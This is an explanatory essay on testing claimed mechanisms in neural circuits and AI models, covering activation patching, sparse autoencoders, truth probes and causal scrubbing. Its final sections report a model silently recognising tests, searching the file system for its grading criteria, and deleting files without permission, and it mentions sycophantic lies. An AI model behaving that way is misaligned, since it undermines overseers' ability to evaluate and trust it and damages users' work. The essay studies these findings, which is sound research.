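Experiments on monkeys point to a similar gap between activity and dynamics. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues perturbed motor cortex directly with light and with electrical current. In a Twitter thread on the study, they report that the task's dynamics operate in a different space from the one that principal component analysis, or the targeted dimensionality reduction of 2013, would identify from the activity. The circuit can strongly amplify some disturbances, and the task's dynamics are oriented to be robust to that amplification. In mouse ALM, by contrast, amplification appears to help form the choice. Both accounts may be right, since the areas and tasks differ, and in both the largest activity is a poor guide to the dynamics. The monkey result is a finding about the perturbed circuit, not a successful prediction by a task-trained network.

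Light and current also affected the dynamics differently, so a null result with one does not imply a null result with the other.

In 2025, Oby and colleagues ran a test without outside stimulation. Their monkeys controlled a display through a brain-computer interface, which converts recorded activity in motor cortex into movement on a screen. The researchers challenged them to change the natural time course of that activity, in some cases by running through it in reverse. If the order of the activity were merely a habit, the monkeys might have managed this with feedback and a reward, but they could not. Because the monkeys generated the activity themselves, it was probably not far outside its normal range.

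The prediction came from the general idea that a network's connections restrict the paths its activity can take, and the experiment did not test any particular trained network. The result is good evidence that such restrictions exist, but it does not show whether they come from connections within motor cortex or from its inputs. Much longer training might also loosen them.

### Where perturbations go wrong

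A common way to silence a patch of cortex is to excite its inhibitory neurons, as the experiment on context memory did. *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* reports that in layer 5 of ALM, light that excites one major class of these neurons lowers their activity. This can happen because the inhibitory neurons get much of their excitation from the neurons they suppress. The effect was absent in ALM's upper layers, so the same light can have different effects at different depths.

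Watkins de Jong and colleagues (2023) recorded hippocampal neurons close to the light and farther away, and found unexpected responses to both stimulation and silencing. Experimenters who don't record during a perturbation may therefore be testing a prediction about a disturbance that didn't occur.

Even a well-measured perturbation is usually coarse. Stimulating a group of neurons moves activity along many directions at once, and the influential directions may make up only a small part of that change. Stimulating thousands of neurons with light could therefore fail to show the effect that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues predict from stimulating a chosen 20 or 30.

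Other areas can also compensate for a disturbance or pass it on. Silencing the motor thalamus makes ALM activity collapse almost completely, so the stable points found in ALM may depend on a loop through both areas rather than on connections within ALM alone.

A result can also fit several mechanisms. For example, *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) includes a model in which a signal passes along a chain of small groups of cells, none of which can hold it for long. The chain produces the steadily rising activity usually credited to an integrator, and runs faster when its input is stronger. Silencing an area during the rise would show that the area contributes to it, but experimenters would have to examine how the activity resumes to tell the chain from an integrator.

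### Building the push into the model

Researchers usually fit a model to undisturbed activity and use perturbations to test it afterwards. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted recurrent networks to recordings of such activity, then tested how well the networks predicted optogenetic trials left out of the fit. Generic networks predicted these trials poorly. Adding realistic features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, could improve the predictions, both in simulations and in mice.

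The alternative is to use the perturbations in the fit. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, the hidden state follows

$$\mathbf x(t+1)=\mathbf m(t)\odot g(\mathbf x(t))+B\,\mathbf u(t)+\text{noise}$$

where *g* is the circuit's own dynamics, **u** is the known stimulation, B determines which hidden variables each stimulation site drives, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An entry of **m** is 0 while stimulation drives that variable and 1 otherwise, so a stimulated variable loses its connection with its own past.

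Without stimulation, a modeller could mix the hidden variables and change *g* to match, and the model would fit the data equally well. Stimulation rules out such mixtures if, for every pair of variables, some intervention drives one and not the other. The data then determine the variables and their dynamics, except for the variables' order, scale and zero points.

In simulations, the method distinguished three decision mechanisms that can produce nearly identical paths of activity when undisturbed: a single resting point with activity driven by the input, a line attractor, and two stable points. Even with perturbation data, a version restricted to linear dynamics wrongly merged the two stable points into one, because a linear model cannot represent two separate stable points.

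The team also used real stimulation data from one macaque and one person with epilepsy. The macaque data covered 685 stimulated trials across 12 sites in the prefrontal cortex, and the nonlinear model predicted responses to new stimulation better than the linear one. For the person with epilepsy, the researchers left one stimulation site out of training. The correlation between predicted and actual responses at that site was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. This result is encouraging, but it rests on ten trials at a site only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and the theory does not guarantee predictions for new sites.

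The theory also assumes that stimulation replaces a variable's ongoing activity, but a real pulse may only add to it. In simulations, the method still worked when this assumption did not fully hold.

The simulations suggest that experiments would work better with many pulses of varied strength and irregular timing, because fits then recovered the hidden dynamics more accurately. Typical experiments use a fixed strength and regular timing. A model's accuracy in reconstructing the recordings was almost useless as a check, because it stayed near its maximum even when the dynamics were wrong. Having the model predict the rest of the trial from the starting state alone was far more revealing.

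For the context task, the models that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted already make opposing predictions about whether a perturbation of activity in prefrontal cortex would grow before it fades.

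## The same kinds of evidence in studies of AI systems

In an artificial network, researchers could run such an experiment in seconds. They can record every unit, they know every input, and they can set any activation to any value. This access removes some of the worst obstacles to studying cortex, such as unrecorded neurons, unmeasured inputs and stimulation with unintended effects. Even so, researchers have disagreed about the mechanisms of very small artificial networks. Most of these networks are feedforward, but the claims about them rest on the same kinds of evidence as the claims about cortex.

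### Two explanations of one small network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Two teams studied networks that receive two rearrangements and must output the combined one. The networks have one hidden layer of rectified units. There are only 14,400 possible input pairs, so a researcher can check them all.

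Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement *a* can have a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

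$$\text{tr}\left[\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right]$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the highest score.

In the network studied most closely, the scores predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs, and removing the rest did no harm. Removing the directions in the hidden layer that carried the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

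In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most units respond to each input with only a few distinct values. For example, a unit might respond identically to every rearrangement that moves the object in position 1 to position 3. Mathematicians call such a set a coset.

A unit can use these values to test where an object ends up. Suppose the rearrangement done first moves the object in position 1 to position *k*, and the second moves the object in position *m* to position 5. The object that starts in position 1 ends in position 5 exactly when *k* = *m*. If the first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit, depending on *k*, and the second contributes the negative of the number for *m*, the sum is zero only if *k* = *m*. There are 25 such tests, one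 for each pair of starting and final positions, and together they identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%, but reversing both signs left it at 100%, as expected if all that matters is whether the two contributions cancel. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

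The close fit to the outputs could not have shown whether the network used the proposed mechanism. For the larger of the two representations, the trace for a rearrangement is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The score for *c* therefore equals the number of objects that *c* and the right answer put in the same position, minus one. A network that counts matching positions produces the same scores without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. As with the paths of 2013, the evidence also fitted a rival mechanism that nobody had yet considered.

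In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both teams had missed. Each of the larger matrices rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space just as the corresponding permutation rearranges the five objects. Each unit involves one pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs units for all 25 pairs. This explains why each unit's weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and why they are constant across cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

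To test how complete each explanation was, they turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, without trying every input. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume the worst case. They trained 100 networks, all almost perfectly accurate. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and many of these had weights that departed from the explanation. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network.

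A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a researcher has to decide how to turn an informal account into a program and may make the program too pessimistic. More worryingly, Stander's interventions gave results in the same direction when repeated on a network that the coset account could not describe. The interventions could have exposed some wrong explanations, but passing them was not strong evidence that an explanation was right.

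Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say the dispute has been reconciled and both original papers were partly correct. This slightly overstates the result, since Wu, Jaburi and colleagues call their work a step towards unification and explain only about half of their networks. The researchers had advantages that nobody has with a language model, including a complete list of inputs and a full mathematical theory of the task.

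### Thousands of explanations that pass

The group networks came from many training runs, so some of the disagreement could have reflected real differences between networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations a single network allows. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

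In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. A common test is to remove the rest of the network and see whether the circuit still gives the right outputs. In this network, 85 different circuits passed perfectly. The team then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, with values that matched the units' activity. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across the circuits.

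Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that act as its variables. They test a match with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, replace the chosen units' activity with their activity on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm, so the interventions did not single out one explanation.

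As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This agrees with the idea that harder tasks leave less freedom, although the freedom here is in how to explain one network rather than in which network training produces.

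XOR probably makes the problem look worse than it would be for a richer task. There are only 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, so a fragment of a network can compute the right one by luck. Two circuits that differ by one redundant connection also count as separate explanations. For a more realistic test, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were only three units wide. The ambiguity can therefore persist with more complicated data, though this network is still far from a language model. They accept that large models may differ, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

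Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works. But claiming that a model uses one particular algorithm requires evidence against the others, because the claim implies that the model does not use them. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity in these experiments. Some of the ambiguity may be real, because a network can contain two parts that each perform the task. A test that removes everything outside a circuit cannot show what the removed parts contributed.

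### High scores from untrained language models

It is unclear which parts of a language model an explanation should refer to. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activity into candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with a very wide hidden layer. It learns to reproduce the activity of one layer of the language model while keeping only a few of its hidden units active at a time. Researchers hope each hidden unit will correspond to one meaningful feature.

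There can be tens of thousands of these features, so researchers often have another AI model describe them. It reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activate the feature. If it judges accurately, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with versions in which random numbers of the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. As a control, they gave the trained model a different random vector each time the same token (a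 word or part of a word) appeared.

In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The result for the smallest models agrees with a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

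A random network can give such results because it passes on structure already present in the text. Suppose the activity entering a layer is **x** = D**z**, where **z** is a long list of features, most of them zero, and D mixes them together. Multiplying by random weights W gives

$$W\mathbf x=(WD)\,\mathbf z$$

The same few features are still active and only their mixture has changed, so a sparse autoencoder may still find them. In toy simulations, random layers with a nonlinear response also seemed to make some activity sparser. Heap and colleagues do not know which effect matters more in the language models.

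The trained models did contain something extra. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *i*. The entropy,

$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain, so it can score well whether or not the model has learned anything. The average score therefore misses a difference that a simple additional measurement picks up.

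Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier, broader title, which said these tools "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that concepts in language tend to be rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in games. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their experiments used only one family of language models.

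The RNN surveys had a similar problem, since trained and untrained networks could score alike. It should be easier to avoid with AI models, because anyone with a model's code can make a random version for comparison. Yet in 2026 Lan and colleagues still list the failure to test a method on random models among the pitfalls of interpretability studies.

### When an intervention creates a pathway

Interchange interventions, also called activation patching, are the nearest equivalent of stimulating a chosen direction of activity in cortex. A researcher can replace only the part of the activity **h** that lies along one direction **v**, a vector of length one. To patch from input A into input B, the new activity is

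$$\mathbf h_{\text{patched}}=\mathbf h_B+\left(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_A-\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_B\right)\mathbf v$$

If the output changes as though the model had seen A, this suggests but does not prove that the model uses **v** to carry the relevant information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed why this can be wrong, using a three-unit network. The network turns an input *x* into the activity (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

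Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged, changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, so the patch looks completely successful. However, it works by taking a difference from the first unit, which cannot affect the output, and writing it into the second, which is normally silent, something the network never does by itself.

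They found what they believe is the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names as the giver of something. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and the sentence ends with John giving milk to someone, the right final word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced the answer to a signal about the order of the names, sent between attention heads, which move information between words. A feedforward layer between those heads seemed to play almost no part.

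Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to look for a direction in that layer that, when patched, would make the model choose the wrong name. The table compares it with a direction found in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. The middle column shows how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would mean no preference remained.

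| Activity replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the feedforward layer's output weights would ignore or its equivalent | 127.5% | 63.1% |

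In the residual stream, patching along the removed part alone changed only 0.4% of answers, so nearly all of that direction's effect came from the part that remained. In the feedforward layer, removing the part that cannot affect the layer's output eliminated most of the effect. Replacing one direction in that layer also had a larger effect than replacing the whole layer, which is suspicious. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the layer's hidden activity do not affect its output, so an optimiser has plenty of room to find misleading combinations.

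In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, would also fail the test of removing the ineffective part. They calculate that removing that part from the third unit's direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

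That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, makes the output 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this example with either calculation. It is more informative in GPT-2, where many directions can affect the output and the two kinds of patch gave different results.

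The reply is stronger on the experiments. Changing 4.2% of answers looks more like a failure to find anything than a convincing false discovery, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues had seen success rates around 85% in other work. They also point out that a patch can halve a tiny preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters. In a further experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues rightly criticise this as overfitting.

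The two teams largely agree about GPT-2 itself. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment, they changed 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the feedforward layer. They also found that the information about name order was spread across several attention heads, since patching any one head in the relevant layer changed no answers.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the purpose of an explanation, as Méloux and colleagues also note. A patch that works is useful for controlling the output, however it works. But if the aim is to find out how the model normally produces its answer, the problem seen in the toy network still applies, because the patch relies on a state that the network never enters on its own. Experimenters who stimulate cortex face the same risk when they drive neurons to unnatural levels of activity, but in an AI model researchers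 can at least compare the patched activity with the full range of normal activity.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

If separately trained networks learned the same mechanisms, an explanation of one would carry over to others. Chughtai and colleagues tested this with 50 networks trained from different random starts on rearrangements of five objects. The networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The same general account seemed to fit networks of two designs trained on seven different mathematical groups. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of possible circuits, but that which of these any one network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

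The later analysis made the choice look less arbitrary. Two of the representations use matrices of the same size, yet networks learned one much more often than the other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the more common one needs a set of only five vectors, so a complete circuit takes 25 units, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 units. Across all the representations, those that needed smaller sets appeared more often.

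How much the networks appear to agree also depends on how detailed the explanation is. All 100 of their networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, but only about half fitted the fuller account of how the units work together. Similarly, the networks in the RNN surveys shared fixed points but differed in the geometry of their activity.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to language models, which Chughtai and colleagues left to future work. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that the early layers of many image models contain similar curve detectors. Comparing language models through sparse autoencoders is harder, because the autoencoders can make two models look more alike or more different than they are. Two models that read the same text might share features tied to single tokens even if they use those features for different computations, since random models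 have such features too. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so a mismatch between two language models may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

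## How to test a claimed mechanism in an AI system

An AI model is easier to experiment on than a brain. Researchers can copy it exactly, run both copies on the same text and change one activation in one of them. If they also fix any random sampling, that change must have caused any difference in the output. No two animals are that alike, and one animal is never in quite the same state twice. Interventions on a model also take so little compute that researchers can repeat them thousands of times, and they do no lasting damage.

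The neuroscientists who designed the context task chose its few variables themselves, whereas a language model has billions of weights and does many things for which nobody has a list of variables to look for. This makes a claimed mechanism harder to test. A language model may also recognise a test. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies a new model, describes signs that the model took its situation for a test. These signs appeared in 7.6% of its turns in test scenarios that did not mention evaluation, usually without the model mentioning this, and in about 0.3% of turns in ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic later reported that another model, Sonnet 5, mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. A mechanism that researchers find during tests may therefore not be the one the model uses in ordinary use.

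### State the claim and its level

Someone might claim that a language model detects false statements using one internal direction. Let **h** be the list of activations in one layer when the model reaches the end of a statement, and let **v** be a unit vector in that direction. The claim could be about behaviour, meaning that the model answers "false" when asked about a false statement. It could be about activity, meaning that **v**·**h** is higher for false statements, so a researcher can use it to tell whether a statement is true. Or it could be about mechanism, meaning that later layers use **v**·**h** to reach the verdict and nothing else about the statement affects it. "Detects" could mean any of the three, so readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another, as many did with the monkey study of 2013.

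Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation (here the direction) from its content (here falsehood). A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, the direction might drive the verdict but represent unfamiliar wording, which often accompanies falsehood, rather than falsehood itself.

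*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts an explanation as mechanistic only if it refers to real entities in the model, traces a causal chain step by step and yields testable predictions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* had already listed a lack of concrete, falsifiable hypotheses among the field's obstacles. A testable claim about the falsehood direction names the model version, the layer, the prompt and the kinds of statement it covers. If its author would accept supporting evidence from any layer and any prompt, almost no result can count against the claim.

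### Build rivals and find where they differ

The engineered networks of Pagan and colleagues showed how much a match can owe to rivals that nobody has built. One rival to the falsehood direction is a direction that responds to names that don't belong together. On plain statements the two agree, but on negated ones they make opposite predictions:

| Statement | High score if **v** tracks falsehood | High score if **v** tracks mismatched names |
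|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | no | no |
| Paris is in Australia | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran this comparison in all 32 layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that learn a direction from labelled examples, on plain statements about cities. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on plain statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements. Only probes from the middle layers did well on both.

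A little algebra explains the reversal. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that truth affects the activity along two perpendicular directions,

$$\mathbf h\approx\bar{\mathbf h}+t\,\mathbf g+t\,n\,\mathbf p$$

where **g** carries truth in general and **p** changes sign under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns roughly **g** + **p**, and its score for a statement is then

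$$t\left(|\mathbf g|^2+n\,|\mathbf p|^2\right)$$

For negated statements this has the wrong sign whenever **p** is longer than **g**. Poulis and colleagues found that in layer 7 the direction that flips accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. In layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in deeper layers the general direction accounted for more than the flipping one. An earlier study that examined only layer 12 had concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, but that structure now looks like a temporary stage in the computation.

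Testing with negation rules out only one rival explanation. The direction might still track whether a statement is what the user expects, rather than whether it is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model pretend to be dishonest. True statements then broke the user's expectation, and the study labelled them as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracks literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracks expectation should score near 1. Probes that worked well across ordinary truths, from definitions to fiction, scored about 0.55, so neither explanation fits.

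The same probes also did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies. In this test, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one. The labels are less reliable here, because a model that defers to an expert may have been persuaded, in which case it isn't lying.

### Try the method where the answer is known

Qian and colleagues' model of a feedforward chain contained a line attractor that the chain itself lacked, which shows why a method needs this test. For the falsehood direction, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable system, a one-layer transformer trained on text in which true statements tend to accompany other true statements. The transformer first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a linear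 subspace, which helped it predict what came next.

Researchers should also test the method on a case where the right answer is "no". Suppose a tiny network has two units, both with activity *t*, and its output depends only on the second. A probe can read *t* perfectly from the first unit, although that unit has no effect on the output. If the method reports the first unit as the network's truth detector, it has failed, and its success on a language model is weaker evidence.

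Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained model, and Heap and colleagues' results with random language models show that this is necessary. Poulis and colleagues' probes for plain statements each had 4,096 weights and 1,116 training examples. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of labels, even shuffled ones, so only its score on new statements is informative. A model with random weights has never learned where Paris is, so a probe trained on it should do no better than chance on cities left out of the probe's training data. If the probe does beat chance, the wording of the statements reveals the answer.

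### Intervene, with the prediction written down first

Vinograd and colleagues' test of a line attractor was persuasive partly because they fitted the model before they stimulated the neurons. Before a similar test of the falsehood direction, researchers might predict three results. First, raising **v**·**h** on new true statements to its usual value for false ones will flip the model's verdict on at least 80% of them, whether plain or negated. Second, shifts of the same size along random directions will flip fewer than 5%. Third, fixing **v**·**h** at its average will reduce the accuracy of the model's verdicts to chance.

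The thresholds are arbitrary, but a failure of any of these predictions would be informative. If the push flips no verdicts, either the direction can be read but later layers don't use it, or the model computed its verdict before the push. If random pushes flip as many verdicts, the effect isn't specific to this direction. If fixing **v**·**h** leaves the verdicts intact, the model can compute them another way, and the claim that it relies on one direction is wrong. The pushed activity should also stay within its normal range, or the intervention may create a pathway that the model never normally uses, as in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

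Ying and colleagues ran a related experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They added truth directions to its activity during 1,024 factual questions and measured the log of the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, while a general direction, which detects falsehood across domains, lowered it by 0.07. These are tiny changes of about 5% and 7% in the ratio itself. The results suggest that the general direction can detect falsehood even though the model doesn't use it. But the experiment tested whether adding a direction improves the model's recall of facts, not whether the model then judges a statement false, so it doesn't settle whether the model uses the general direction.

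### Repeat, and report what is missing

Some of the networks trained by Turner and colleagues behaved alike until a pulse came later than any in training. Truth probes also need testing on inputs unlike those they were trained on. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The statements about five cities are also longer, so the harder counting may not be the only cause of the lower score.

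Comparing directions requires some care. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two probes can look nearly perpendicular and still give similar scores, because the activity hardly varies along most dimensions. Ying and colleagues therefore used

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\mathbf b}{\sqrt{\mathbf a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\mathbf a}\,\sqrt{\mathbf b^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\mathbf b}}$$

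where Σ is the covariance of the test activity. This predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The success is less surprising than it sounds, since the formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Nobody can afford to train a frontier model thirty times from different random starts, as the surveys of small networks did, but researchers can at least compare model families, sizes and stages of training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. It tests this on Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but counts any score above 0.5 as success. Further training can also weaken a result. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter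 model before chat tuning and 0.62 afterwards.

A report should include the settings that failed, as the dispute over grid cells showed. For the falsehood direction, these include the layers and prompts tried, the statements it misclassifies, and how much of the model's true-or-false judgment remains when the direction is held constant. Current evidence supports the claim only in part. Ying and colleagues could train a single direction that worked across all their domains, including sycophancy. But when they removed it and trained again, they found another, and then three more, all perpendicular to one another and accurate across domains. The information is therefore not confined to one direction, and nobody has shown that the model uses any of them to judge whether a statement is true.

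### Proposed standards

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis by replacing activity inside the model in ways that should not hurt performance if the hypothesis is true. If only a statement's truth or falsehood matters, the value of **v**·**h** can come from any other statement with the same truth value. Activity that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any statement. The method makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once. It then scores the model on a scale where 0% is its performance with shuffled labels and 100% is its normal performance.

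Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, but a fuller one that combined them scored 72%. A more detailed explanation allows more swaps and has more chances to fail, so a higher score can just reflect a vaguer claim. In a second model, the widely accepted explanation of how it continues a repeated pattern recovered only 35% of performance. Adding further routes for the information raised this to 86%.

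Scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. With plain statements only, "mismatched names" would pass as easily as "false". It also judges an explanation by the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, add direct checks on the steps in between. They write the explanation as a program with as many steps as the model. For step *i*, let **h**ᵢ be the model's activity, aᵢ the program's value, and α*ᵢ* a rule that translates activity into such values. Two of their four axioms are

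$$\Pr\left[\alpha_i(\mathbf h_i)=a_i\right]\ge 1-\varepsilon,\qquad \Pr\left[\alpha_i(\mathbf h_i)=g_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(\mathbf h_{i-1})\big)\right]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where g*ᵢ* is the program's step *i*. The left-hand one runs the program from the beginning, and the right-hand one tests each step on its own, starting from the model's actual state. Both are necessary because small errors add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on 20%. The other two axioms translate the program's values back into activity, put them into the model in place of one step or of all the steps so far, and require the same output.

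These checks take little compute. If 1,000 random inputs produce no violation, the error rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But this bound holds only for inputs of the same kind, and applying the axioms requires a program that describes the whole computation. Palumbo and colleagues had such programs for a model that does modular addition and a small transformer that solves logic puzzles with five variables. Nobody has one for a large language model. The result also depends heavily on the translation rule, because an elaborate rule could itself perform the computation attributed to the model.

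Researchers can use models with known mechanisms, such as the partly synthetic transformers in the 2024 collection InterpBench, to test an interpretability method, but not to test a particular explanation of a different model.

In 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed keeping track of evidence on a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and partial findings, then turn the useful lessons into guidelines, such as following a probe with a causal intervention. Software would trace which claims rest on which assumptions, so the failure on negated statements would flag every result that relied on an early-layer probe. They caution against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist. The plan depends on volunteers they have yet to recruit, and it would organise tests but not supply them. Of these proposals, causal scrubbing is the easiest to apply to a claim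 like the falsehood direction, provided the data include statements for which the rival explanations predict different results.

### Internal evidence in safety reports

Anthropic's April 2026 system card shows how a laboratory uses such evidence. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features, as well as directions associated with emotions and personality traits. They also used an "activation verbalizer", a model trained to describe activations in English, though Anthropic warns that it can invent details.

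One use of the features was to search training transcripts for problematic behaviour. The researchers chose features linked to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts, and flagged transcripts in which these were unusually active. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. This use doesn't require a theory of mechanism, because a person can check what the model did by reading the flagged transcript.

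The stronger evidence concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The team cut real coding sessions short just before such an action and had the model continue them many times with a direction added to its activity. Directions for peaceful and relaxed states made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while those for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Consistent with this, the positive directions were more active than usual before destructive actions in unaltered sessions. But the team tested a large panel of candidates and the effect of emotions surprised them, so they explained the result after the fact. They could test the explanation as a prediction on new sessions.

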